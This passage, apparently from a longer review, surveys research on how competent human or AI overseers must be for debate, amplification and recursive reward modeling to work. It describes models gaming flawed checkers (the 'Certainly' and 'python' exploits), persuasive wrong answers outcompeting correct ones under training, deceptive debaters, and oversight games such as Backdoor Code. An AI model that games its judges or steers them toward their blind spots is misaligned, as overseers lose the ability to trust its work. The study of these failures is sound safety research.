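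A low-bandwidth overseer must also know which ways of splitting a task are safe. Saunders gives the example of an AI deciding what its user wants it to do. The seemingly harmless split into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user, which could be wrong. A person who saw the whole situation might notice that the action was a bad idea. Limiting bandwidth therefore makes the overseer harder to corrupt, but it also requires somebody to turn good sense into explicit rules beforehand. Saunders warns that people who find amplification plausible may be imagining a high-bandwidth overseer, while Christiano considers the low-bandwidth version more likely to work.

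### Can a bigger team always understand more?

Whether a restricted overseer is good enough depends on a property called universality. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is impossible for people to understand. If people are universal, developers can overcome a team's limits by making it larger, but if they are not, adding members eventually stops helping.

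His provisional definition compares a system that answers questions, such as a team of people, with a simpler computation, such as a neural network that the team oversees. The team is universal if it is better informed than any such computation. To define "better informed", Christiano uses the point of view of an observer who may learn what both of them believe. Let E be the observer's expectation, E₁ the team's and E₂ the network's. E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every quantity X within fixed limits and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

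E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

This means the observer always trusts the team, even after learning the network's estimate. If the team estimates that a bridge will cost ten million pounds and the network's estimate is twenty million, the observer expects it to cost about ten million.

The requirement is demanding. Suppose the network recognises dogs in pictures using rules that nobody designed but that have worked well on past pictures. The team has to be able to understand everything those rules imply about a new picture. In return, universality would offer some safety, because if the network formed a plan to trick the team, the observer would not expect the plan to succeed.

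Universality also depends on the observer. A debate with Alice as the judge can't be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he believes she knows everything he knows. Limiting what a person can read causes the same problem, because it removes knowledge they could have used. Christiano suggests assessing a restricted overseer from an equally restricted point of view. He admits that somebody then has to decide whether that point of view is good enough, which risks assuming the answer.

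### Would a median person do?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that many limited people can add up to a system that is both highly capable and safe. He calls the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese sentences by following rules. That person can't use the room to order a favourite dish, because they don't know what the sentences mean. Similarly, if good people each follow local instructions and nobody understands the whole, their goodness can't affect the result.

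Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that is hard to understand without calculus. The workers start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their only day. He can't see how they could invent the method except by operating a machine whose workings they don't understand. He isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent the wheel. If their team ran a powerful search for whatever they approved of, he expects the search would find ways to manipulate them.

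Christiano, whose replies appear within Yudkowsky's text, thinks that people, even those with only a short time, will eventually converge on good enough answers. He agrees that a team of well-meaning people can carry out a search with bad aims, and that amplification works only if it can improve ability without such a search. He thinks the disagreement is about whether people can split up cognitive work, and he hopes to settle it with simple experiments.

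Participants in an online discussion disagreed similarly about Fermat's Last Theorem, which took very clever people a long time to prove. A sceptic would be surprised if a huge tree of copies of the median person, each working for an hour, could find a valid proof. A defender of amplification agreed but replied that developers could pick an excellent person and train them for the job. The sceptic doubted that even copies of Euclid could do it, since in some areas of mathematics just reading the definitions would use up the hour. The sceptic also thought an absolute threshold was unlikely to fall between a median person and an unusually clever one, because the difference between them was too small.

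A large enough tree of copies could still find a proof by generating every possible one and checking each line. But the sceptic expected some of the generated text to be persuasive enough to corrupt the copies reading it. Both disputes therefore depend on whether a team can understand something that none of its members understands, and neither side had experimental evidence to settle that.

### A hundred answers at 99%

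Reliability matters as well as understanding, because a combined answer may depend on many sub-answers. Suppose it depends on 100, all of which must be right. If each is 99% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that to 95% would require each sub-answer to be right about 99.95% of the time.

Many conclusions hold even if a few sub-answers are wrong. For example, an estimate of a trip's cost barely changes if one of forty prices is off by a few pounds. But the calculation also assumes that the overseer asked the right questions, and reliable answers to the wrong questions don't help.

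Christiano and colleagues found that errors compounded only mildly when they used amplification to train a neural network on five types of puzzle. In one type, the network had to work out where an item would end up after the same shuffle was applied many times to 64 items. The question of where it would be after 32 shuffles can be split into where it would be after 16, and where an item starting from that position would be after another 16. Accuracy fell slightly at each further level of splitting, because each answer depended on several from the level below. The network still learned to solve the puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than when trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program replaced the human and always split the questions sensibly, so, as Christiano and colleagues note, the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

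### Ought's experiments with people

The research organisation Ought (2018) worked on two web apps to investigate what people can do. Mosaic organises a problem as a tree of questions, and Relay lets participants find their own ways of dividing it up.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers used Relay in late 2018 to work on problems that combine mathematics and programming, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone new. The players started 40 problems and solved four, after 48 hours of work in total. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The longest chain had 41 players and ended with a mistake still in one line of code, because it was hard to find in ten minutes.

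This result is only weak evidence against amplification. Each problem received an average of only 72 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so many problems might have remained unsolved even if one person had done all the work. Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare the results with solo work, and they think players might improve with experience. One participant recalled needing the whole ten minutes just to read what others had tried, and making the most progress when there was a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole problem. By that account, dividing the task well mattered at least as much as programming skill.

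Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each estimated how likely one step was to be valid. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

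The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Judges who saw no argument guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims, about what chance would give. With arguments of about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and choosing it the same way for judges who saw no argument gave an accuracy of 55%. Other passing marks reduced the accuracy with four-step arguments to 59% or 55%.

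The method may have rejected so many true claims because judges' errors compound across steps. If judges pass a valid step 80% of the time, a valid argument with four steps will pass only 41% of the time. But experts' errors also contributed to 8 of the 12 wrong rejections in an analysis with a different passing mark.

The same analysis found nine wrong acceptances, and in eight of them the judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing. The second expert could reply only with quotations and so couldn't say that something was missing. Similarly, the honest debater in the digit experiment couldn't reveal an empty spot. Some quotations were also misleading out of context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through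 the review.

Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought didn't compare stronger judges with weaker ones, so the experiment can't locate a competence floor. It shows that splitting an argument into steps doesn't guarantee that each step is easy to judge.

### The first agent has no helper

In recursive reward modeling, the overseer has to split up an evaluation instead of a question. Leike and colleagues describe a sequence of agents in which the user trains the first, A₁, with unaided feedback. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

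Leike and colleagues compare the argument for this scheme to a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. The first case here is a person who can evaluate A₁ well enough without help. For the fantasy novel, most educated people could do this, since they could summarise a plot or check the grammar themselves. But if the final agent has to write a scientific paper, its helper may have to check whether the experiments were sound, and a user who can't recognise an unsound experiment can't train that helper directly. The user would need a longer chain that starts with something easier to judge, and such a chain may not exist.

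Each further case relies on evaluating being easier than doing, which isn't true of every task. If an AI answers "yes" when asked whether a bridge will hold, checking the answer may take as much work as producing it. Leike and colleagues argue that the user can restore evaluation's advantage by also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

The user also needs a complete list of what to evaluate. If the list omits an aspect, the new agent may optimise it in an undesirable direction. A traveller whose helpers check prices and connections but not safety could end up rewarding dangerous routes. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list and another could point out what is missing. The user would then need less imagination but would still have to recognise a good suggestion.

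An error early in the chain can affect everything after it. Suppose a user can't tell a complete plot summary from one that omits the plot's contradictions. The user rewards A₁ for summaries that read smoothly, then relies on those summaries to rate the novels A₂ writes. A₂'s novels can then contain contradictions without losing reward. If contradictions make a novel easier to write or more exciting, training will encourage them.

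Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors grow or shrink along the chain. If an error rate of 1% grew by half at each level, it would reach 7.6% after five levels, but if it halved each time, it would fall to 0.03%. They suggest that using several helpers, or training agents to look for mistakes, might make errors shrink. If errors do shrink, a mediocre unaided human may be enough to start the chain, but if they grow, starting with even a very good one only delays the problem.

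### Summarising books without reading them

OpenAI ran an early large-scale test of these ideas by training GPT-3 to summarise whole books (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The model could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into short sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book.

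At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text the model had used to write it, which at higher levels was a set of summaries. Asking them to read whole books would have made each example more than 50 times as expensive.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven and more than 15% scored five, but on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. Scores for whole books were also much lower than scores for any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. A model trained only on the first two levels, and only on the opening part of each book, did about as well as one trained on the whole procedure.

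In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater comparing the summary with the same passage would have had little reason to object, and a rater at the next level would have seen only the summary. As with the hidden coin, more capable raters would probably have done no better unless they already knew the novel.

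Chapter summaries can also lose gradual developments, such as resentment between two characters that builds up through many small details, because each detail may be too minor to include. But someone who suspects a mistake about an isolated fact can trace it down through the summaries to the original text, which is easier than searching the whole book.

### Three different jobs

| | Debate | Amplification | Recursive reward modeling |
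|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's job | Decide who wins | Split a question and combine the answers | Rate work using the helpers' reports |
| What the overseer must get right without help | The last disputed step | Every question too simple to split | The evaluation of the first agent |
| What else the scheme needs | An honest debater who can find and explain the flaw | Teams that can do what a single copy can't | Evaluation that stays easier than the task |
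| How an overseer's mistake spreads | Debaters steer towards it | Answers that depend on it may also be wrong | Later agents may learn to exploit it |

The same person might be good enough for one of these jobs but not for another. A careful but unimaginative person might do better as a debate judge, because the debaters decide what to argue about. A good organiser who is easily persuaded might do better at amplification, as long as nobody is trying to attack the system. A minimum competence measured with debate judges therefore might not apply to people who have to split up questions or evaluations.

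## Would failure be sudden or gradual as the overseer gets weaker?

An overseer who becomes slightly less accurate makes slightly more mistakes. Failure is sudden only if something magnifies that small difference. Majority voting can do this because it combines many verdicts, and training can do it because it repeatedly rewards the same kind of answer. Without either, oversight should decline gradually on average, though it could still fail suddenly on individual questions.

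### A hundred and one judges

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes that contains a sharp threshold. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Members vote independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and each has the same chance of being right. As the group grows, its accuracy rises toward 100% if that chance is above 50% and falls if it is below. In the second case the best group size is one, according to MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem*.

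| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |

When each judge's accuracy falls from 55% to 45%, a single judge gets modestly worse, but the majority vote of 1,001 judges goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. The change is less abrupt with 101 judges. If each is right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 66% of the time.

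In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems. That assumption fits a debate about whether 91 is prime better than one about where to go on holiday. The assumption that voters are independent causes more trouble in practice. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe it as "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

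Voting can't correct a bias that the judges share. Suppose 101 judges are each right 55% of the time on average. On 80% of the questions, each judge is right 65% of the time. The other 20% involve a common misconception, and each judge is right on only 15% of those. The majority gets almost all of the first kind right and almost all of the second kind wrong, including the 15% that a single judge would have gotten right. Its overall accuracy is therefore about 80%, and adding more judges can't improve on that.

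AI judges share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Individually, the models were right between 64% and 72% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such pair on average.

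Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

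When three independent judges are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only 57% of the time, and when each is right 45% of the time, their majority is right 43% of the time. As AI judges get weaker, the accuracy of a small panel should therefore decline almost as gradually as a single judge's, rather than suddenly like that of the large crowd in Condorcet's jury theorem.

### When verdicts become rewards

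In a common form of training, an AI writes several answers to the same question, a judge approves or rejects each one, and the training algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. This helps only if the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Statisticians call the difference Youden's J:

J = share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers approved

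The first share is the true-positive rate and the second is the false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge who tosses a coin or approves everything, and negative for a judge who approves wrong answers more often than right ones.

Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J is 0.30. If half the AI's answers are right, the average approval rate is 75%. The rate for right answers is 15 percentage points above that average and the rate for wrong ones is 15 points below it, so training makes right answers more common, even though the judge approves most wrong ones.

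Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for how the probability of a wrong answer, p, changes during this kind of training:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. The break-even point is J = 0. As long as J stays above zero, a worse judge only slows the AI down, and it eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect judge.

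But J can fall during training even if the judge never changes, because J depends on which wrong answers the AI gives. Suppose 5% of the wrong answers are persuasive at first, and the judge approves 98% of those and 58% of the rest, which gives 60% overall. A simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate in every round, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

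| Round | Right answers | J | Answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 | 75% |
| 5 | 85% | 0.15 | 88% |
| 9 | 89% | −0.02 | 90% |
| 20 | 78% | −0.08 | 92% |
| 40 | 40% | −0.08 | 95% |
| 60 | 11% | −0.08 | 97% |

The AI improves for nine rounds, mainly because ordinary wrong answers disappear. By then more than 80% of the remaining wrong answers are persuasive, J is negative, and accuracy starts to fall. The judge's approval rate rises throughout, so developers who watched only that number would think the AI was still improving.

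In this model, the eventual outcome depends on whether the judge approves persuasive wrong answers more often than right ones. If the judge approved 89% of the persuasive wrong answers instead of 98%, right answers would eventually dominate. If it approved 91%, the persuasive wrong answers would eventually dominate, but they would take about 270 rounds to become as common as right ones. After 60 rounds, the AI would be right about 98% of the time with the 89% judge and 91% of the time with the 91% judge. A tiny difference between judges can therefore decide the outcome of very long training while making only a small difference to a short run.

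### Training with unreliable judges

Rad and colleagues tested the break-even point by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They used a set of tests to determine whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| J | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Problems solved after training |
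|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The gains shrank gradually as J fell to zero, and a further drop of 0.1 wiped out nearly all of the model's ability. Approving wrong answers also did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same J. The runs were too short to confirm that all judges with a positive J would lead to the same final accuracy.

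Developers can also make the transition smoother by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This penalty is common, but Rad and colleagues left it out of these runs. According to their equations, it makes accuracy settle at an intermediate level that changes smoothly with J. The same judge could therefore cause a collapse without the penalty but only a mild decline with it.

Random flips are an easy test of an oversight scheme, because an AI can't learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that had a predictable flaw. In one version, the checker approved any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word but mostly kept its correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below what it reached with a perfect checker. In another, the checker approved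 any answer containing "python". The model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

In a third version, the checker approved wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 training steps it was approving nearly everything, and the model stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues then made the checker stricter, so that it approved close answers only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. The stricter checkers made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with them ended up less accurate. A minimum accuracy couldn't have separated good checkers from bad ones here, because the checkers that started out more accurate did more damage.

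*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found the same pattern. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that the AI could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A judge with 81% accuracy on both right and wrong answers would have a J of 0.62, far above the theoretical break-even point. Another study trained models on medical questions, with an AI judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one.

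But the decline in the worked example is not inevitable. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained some copies of small models on programming tasks with about three tests each, and other copies on the same tasks with about a hundred tests each. The weaker tests passed some wrong programs, which inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of these wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet the two groups differed by only 0.2 points on new problems, and wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training. One reason may be that correct programs also pass the weak tests, so wrong programs have no advantage. In the worked example, persuasive wrong answers win only because the judge prefers them to right ones. Zhang's models were also small, and 400 training steps may have been too few for them to find better ways to exploit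 the weak tests.

J can also fall because the AI is more capable to begin with. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers and found that stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from that study in which a checker's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model got stronger. At 17%, J would be negative for any checker that approved fewer than 83% of right answers. The capability gap would have caused this failure, since the checker itself had not got worse.

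### A slope with two flat ends

Engels and colleagues model the capability gap directly, using the chess formula that turns the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. Each player has a general rating, g, and a separate rating for skill at a particular oversight game, E:

- E = E₁ if g is at or below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

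Between two levels of general ability, g₁ and g₂, each additional point of general ability adds α points of skill. Below g₁ the player is too weak for differences in general ability to matter, and above g₂ there is nothing left to learn.

On the slope, an overseer's chance of winning falls smoothly as it gets weaker, at a rate that depends on α. Suppose an overseer and its opponent start out even, and the overseer then loses 100 points of general ability. Its chance of winning drops from 50% to 43% if α is 0.5, and to 15% if α is 3. The larger drop could easily look like a threshold in an experiment with only a few overseers.

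An overseer that weakens past g₁ reaches the lower plateau, a competence floor where it stops getting worse at the game. If its opponent is strong, it will have been losing long before it reaches this floor. Even on the plateau, it may still win half the time against an equally weak opponent.

Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The trick is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16, because the player can then reach the next number in the series whatever the opponent adds. The researchers had language models write programs to play the game. The results showed all three phases, staying flat among the weakest models, then rising, then flattening again once models had found the trick.

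They then ran four oversight games: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. In Mafia, the overseers are villagers who try to identify a hidden killer through discussion. In Debate, the overseer is the judge.

| Game | Overseer's skill as general rating rises | Opponent's skill as general rating rises | Estimated success of nested oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
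| Mafia | Rises more steeply than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises only slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column covers a chain in which a trusted overseer checks a slightly stronger AI, which checks a stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Suppose α is 1 for both sides, the target is 400 points above the first overseer, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability. A single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%. Without that advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. The figures in the table use the best number of steps for each game, and they fall further as the target gets stronger. Debate's result looks much better than the rest mainly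 because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

Engels and colleagues report a lower plateau only for the counting game. The lack of one in the other four games is weak evidence against a floor, because the models they tested spanned only 274 rating points and a floor below the weakest model would not have shown up. The nested estimates also extend the fitted lines well beyond that range, on the assumption that the lines never flatten.

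The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Sampling error is small, at most eight points either way for the models in the study, but it is less clear that the votes measure the ability to oversee. Voters may partly reward a pleasant style, and Engels and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve in the counting game. Gemma-2-9B is rated slightly higher than Qwen-2-72B, a model eight times its size. In debates on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, judges with higher ratings did hardly any better than the rest. The ratings did predict how well models judged on three other sets of questions, but each set contributed only 20 questions.

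A poor measure of ability can also hide a threshold. If judges above and below the threshold have the same chatbot rating, their results average out, and the curve rises gradually where a better measure would show a jump.

### Many cliffs can look like a slope

Even a perfect measure of a judge's ability might not reveal a threshold, because the threshold may differ from question to question. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on questions within its ability and 20% of the time on harder ones, where a dishonest debater can mislead it. If the thresholds are spread evenly between ratings of 1,000 and 1,400, a judge rated 1,100 can handle a quarter of the questions and is right 39% of the time overall. A judge rated 1,200 is right 57.5% of the time, and one rated 1,300 is right 76% of the time. Average accuracy rises in a straight line, even though accuracy on each question jumps from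 20% to 95% at its threshold.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes two alternatives to a single sharp threshold. There could be a wide intermediate region, or the threshold could vary between questions. Either could produce a smooth curve, so a smooth curve doesn't show which is right. A sudden drop in the average across questions would be more informative, because it would mean that many questions had thresholds close together.

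Overseers with the same average accuracy can perform very differently, depending on how their errors are spread across questions. If a judge has a 57.5% chance of being right on every question, the majority vote of 101 such judges, erring independently, is right about 94% of the time. If each judge is instead right 95% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the other half, the majority is right only half the time, and debaters can learn to steer towards the questions where the majority fails. To tell these cases apart, researchers need results for each question from judges of different ability.

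Zhou and colleagues came closer to this by grouping problems by difficulty. They had models check answers without any debate, and compared how well each model solved problems with how well it checked them. On easy problems, better solvers were hardly better checkers. On medium problems, checking improved steadily with solving ability, and on hard ones they describe the relationship as "threshold-limited". Each group averages over hundreds of problems, so the steady improvement on medium problems could be made up of many separate thresholds.

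## How accurate have human judges been in debate trials?

An early, informal test of debate on people failed because the judge misunderstood the question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a debate between two experts, one of them lying, about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. BPP contains the problems a program can solve in polynomial time if it may toss coins and occasionally be wrong, and most researchers believe it equals P. The debaters could show a short extract from a definition on Wikipedia, but not from any page that answered the question. A layperson sat in on the debate but said little, and several others later read the transcript. Even the layperson who had been there chose the liar. The honest debater didn't know what this judge was thinking, and so never corrected a misunderstanding that would have been easy to clear up. In the next debate,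 Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

One debate can't establish the minimum competence a judge needs, and this judge may have been able to follow the argument once someone had explained the question.

### Arguments that made no difference

Two formal trials in 2022 found no benefit from debate. Both used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 crowdworkers to choose between a right and a wrong answer, with 90 seconds to look at the story. The workers saw either the story alone, the story with short extracts that professional writers had picked to support each answer, or the story with both the extracts and the writers' arguments.

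With the story alone, judges' accuracy was between 62.5% and 70.2%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding extracts raised it to between 72.3% and 74.0%, but adding arguments to the extracts brought no further improvement, with accuracy between 67.7% and 71.7%.

The writers had worked separately, so none had answered another's points. The same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They tested 32 freelance judges, kept the better half and gave them five minutes for each judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

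These results could mean that the judges were too weak to use the arguments, but there are simpler explanations. The judges could look at the story themselves, which left less for an argument to add, and they couldn't question the people who wrote the arguments. Also, 21 of the 91 workers surveyed from the single-turn trial had decided to ignore the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. These workers did about as well as those who read the arguments.

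### Judging a story from a few quotations

Michael and colleagues got a positive result with the same kind of question by hiding the story from the judge. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could read and quote from the whole story, and software marked genuine quotations for the judge. An average debate revealed 3.5% of the story. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was just statistically significant. Without help, they would have been guessing. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or contained mistakes.

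Consultancy did worse mainly because human consultants could lie well, and those arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so the advantage of debate disappeared. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, and it also repeated itself in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people.

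Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stronger AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and the same model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges, chosen from 30 recruits, again saw only the question, the arguments and verified quotations. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate run, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript. This is surprising given the debate about P and BPP, but questions about a story are harder to misunderstand.

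Human judges were less accurate when weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, debated. The questions were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is consistent with Michael and colleagues' finding that better debaters help the judge. Within the range of debaters tested so far, a wider capability gap has not made human judges less accurate. Anthropic's debate progress update from autumn 2023 used the same questions and trained its debaters by reinforcement learning. According to Khan and colleagues, its debates lasted a single turn and had no human judges, so it gives no evidence about human accuracy.

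In the later, successful trials, judges could no longer see the story, the debates had more rounds than in 2022, and the debaters answered each other directly. Debate was also compared with an easier baseline, consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that consultancy can induce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Neither later trial with people included the tougher comparison from 2022, in which judges saw quotations without arguments. Khan and colleagues did run it with model judges, who did better with the quotations alone. Some of the benefit to people may therefore have come from having two opponents select the evidence, rather than from their arguments.

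### Judges who start out wrong

The threshold hypothesis is mainly about judges who have an opinion to defend, because Irving and Askell feared that debate would reinforce a weak judge's prejudices. Judges of an unfamiliar story have no such opinion, but two later trials recruited people with mistaken beliefs.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and selected as judges 34 who accepted the scientific consensus about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The judges could question the AIs between rounds and had to decide whether claims such as "cloth masks block less than surgical ones" were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

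The trial by Carro and colleagues used questions about little-known technology and had no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. The judges were ordinary users of the recruitment site Prolific, and each judged one question. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Before the debate, each judge also said which of two general claims they believed, for example that scientists have captured an image of a black hole or that they never have.

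| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Technology, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Technology, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

Accuracy rose in both the second and fourth rows, where it should have fallen if debate amplified these judges' bias. The COVID-19 result is the weaker test because the sceptics were almost as accurate as the others before the debates began, so their general beliefs can't have handicapped them much on these particular claims.

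In the technology trial, the false belief seriously handicapped the judges who held it. Debate more than doubled their accuracy, but they were still wrong more often than right. Their verdicts give a J (the share of right answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved) of about −0.11, so training an AI on verdicts like theirs would make wrong answers more common. This group had only 45 people, so their true accuracy after debate could be above 50%. The improvement was statistically reliable for the two belief groups combined, but not for this group alone.

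Even that combined result is open to doubt. The 92 people who read debates finished at 57.6% accuracy, which could plausibly be chance in a sample of that size, and they happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more mistakes to correct. Two other groups in the study, totaling 232 people, read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than chance, so debate did help these judges, but only modestly.

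Whether debate corrects a judge's mistaken view seems to depend more on how firmly the judge holds it than on which view it is. Rahman and colleagues found that debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers judges had given with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those given with high confidence. Debate did better than consultancy mostly because fewer judges abandoned correct answers. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. When a consultant argued for a false answer and the judge had started with the right one, the judge was persuaded about half the time.

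### How much judges differ

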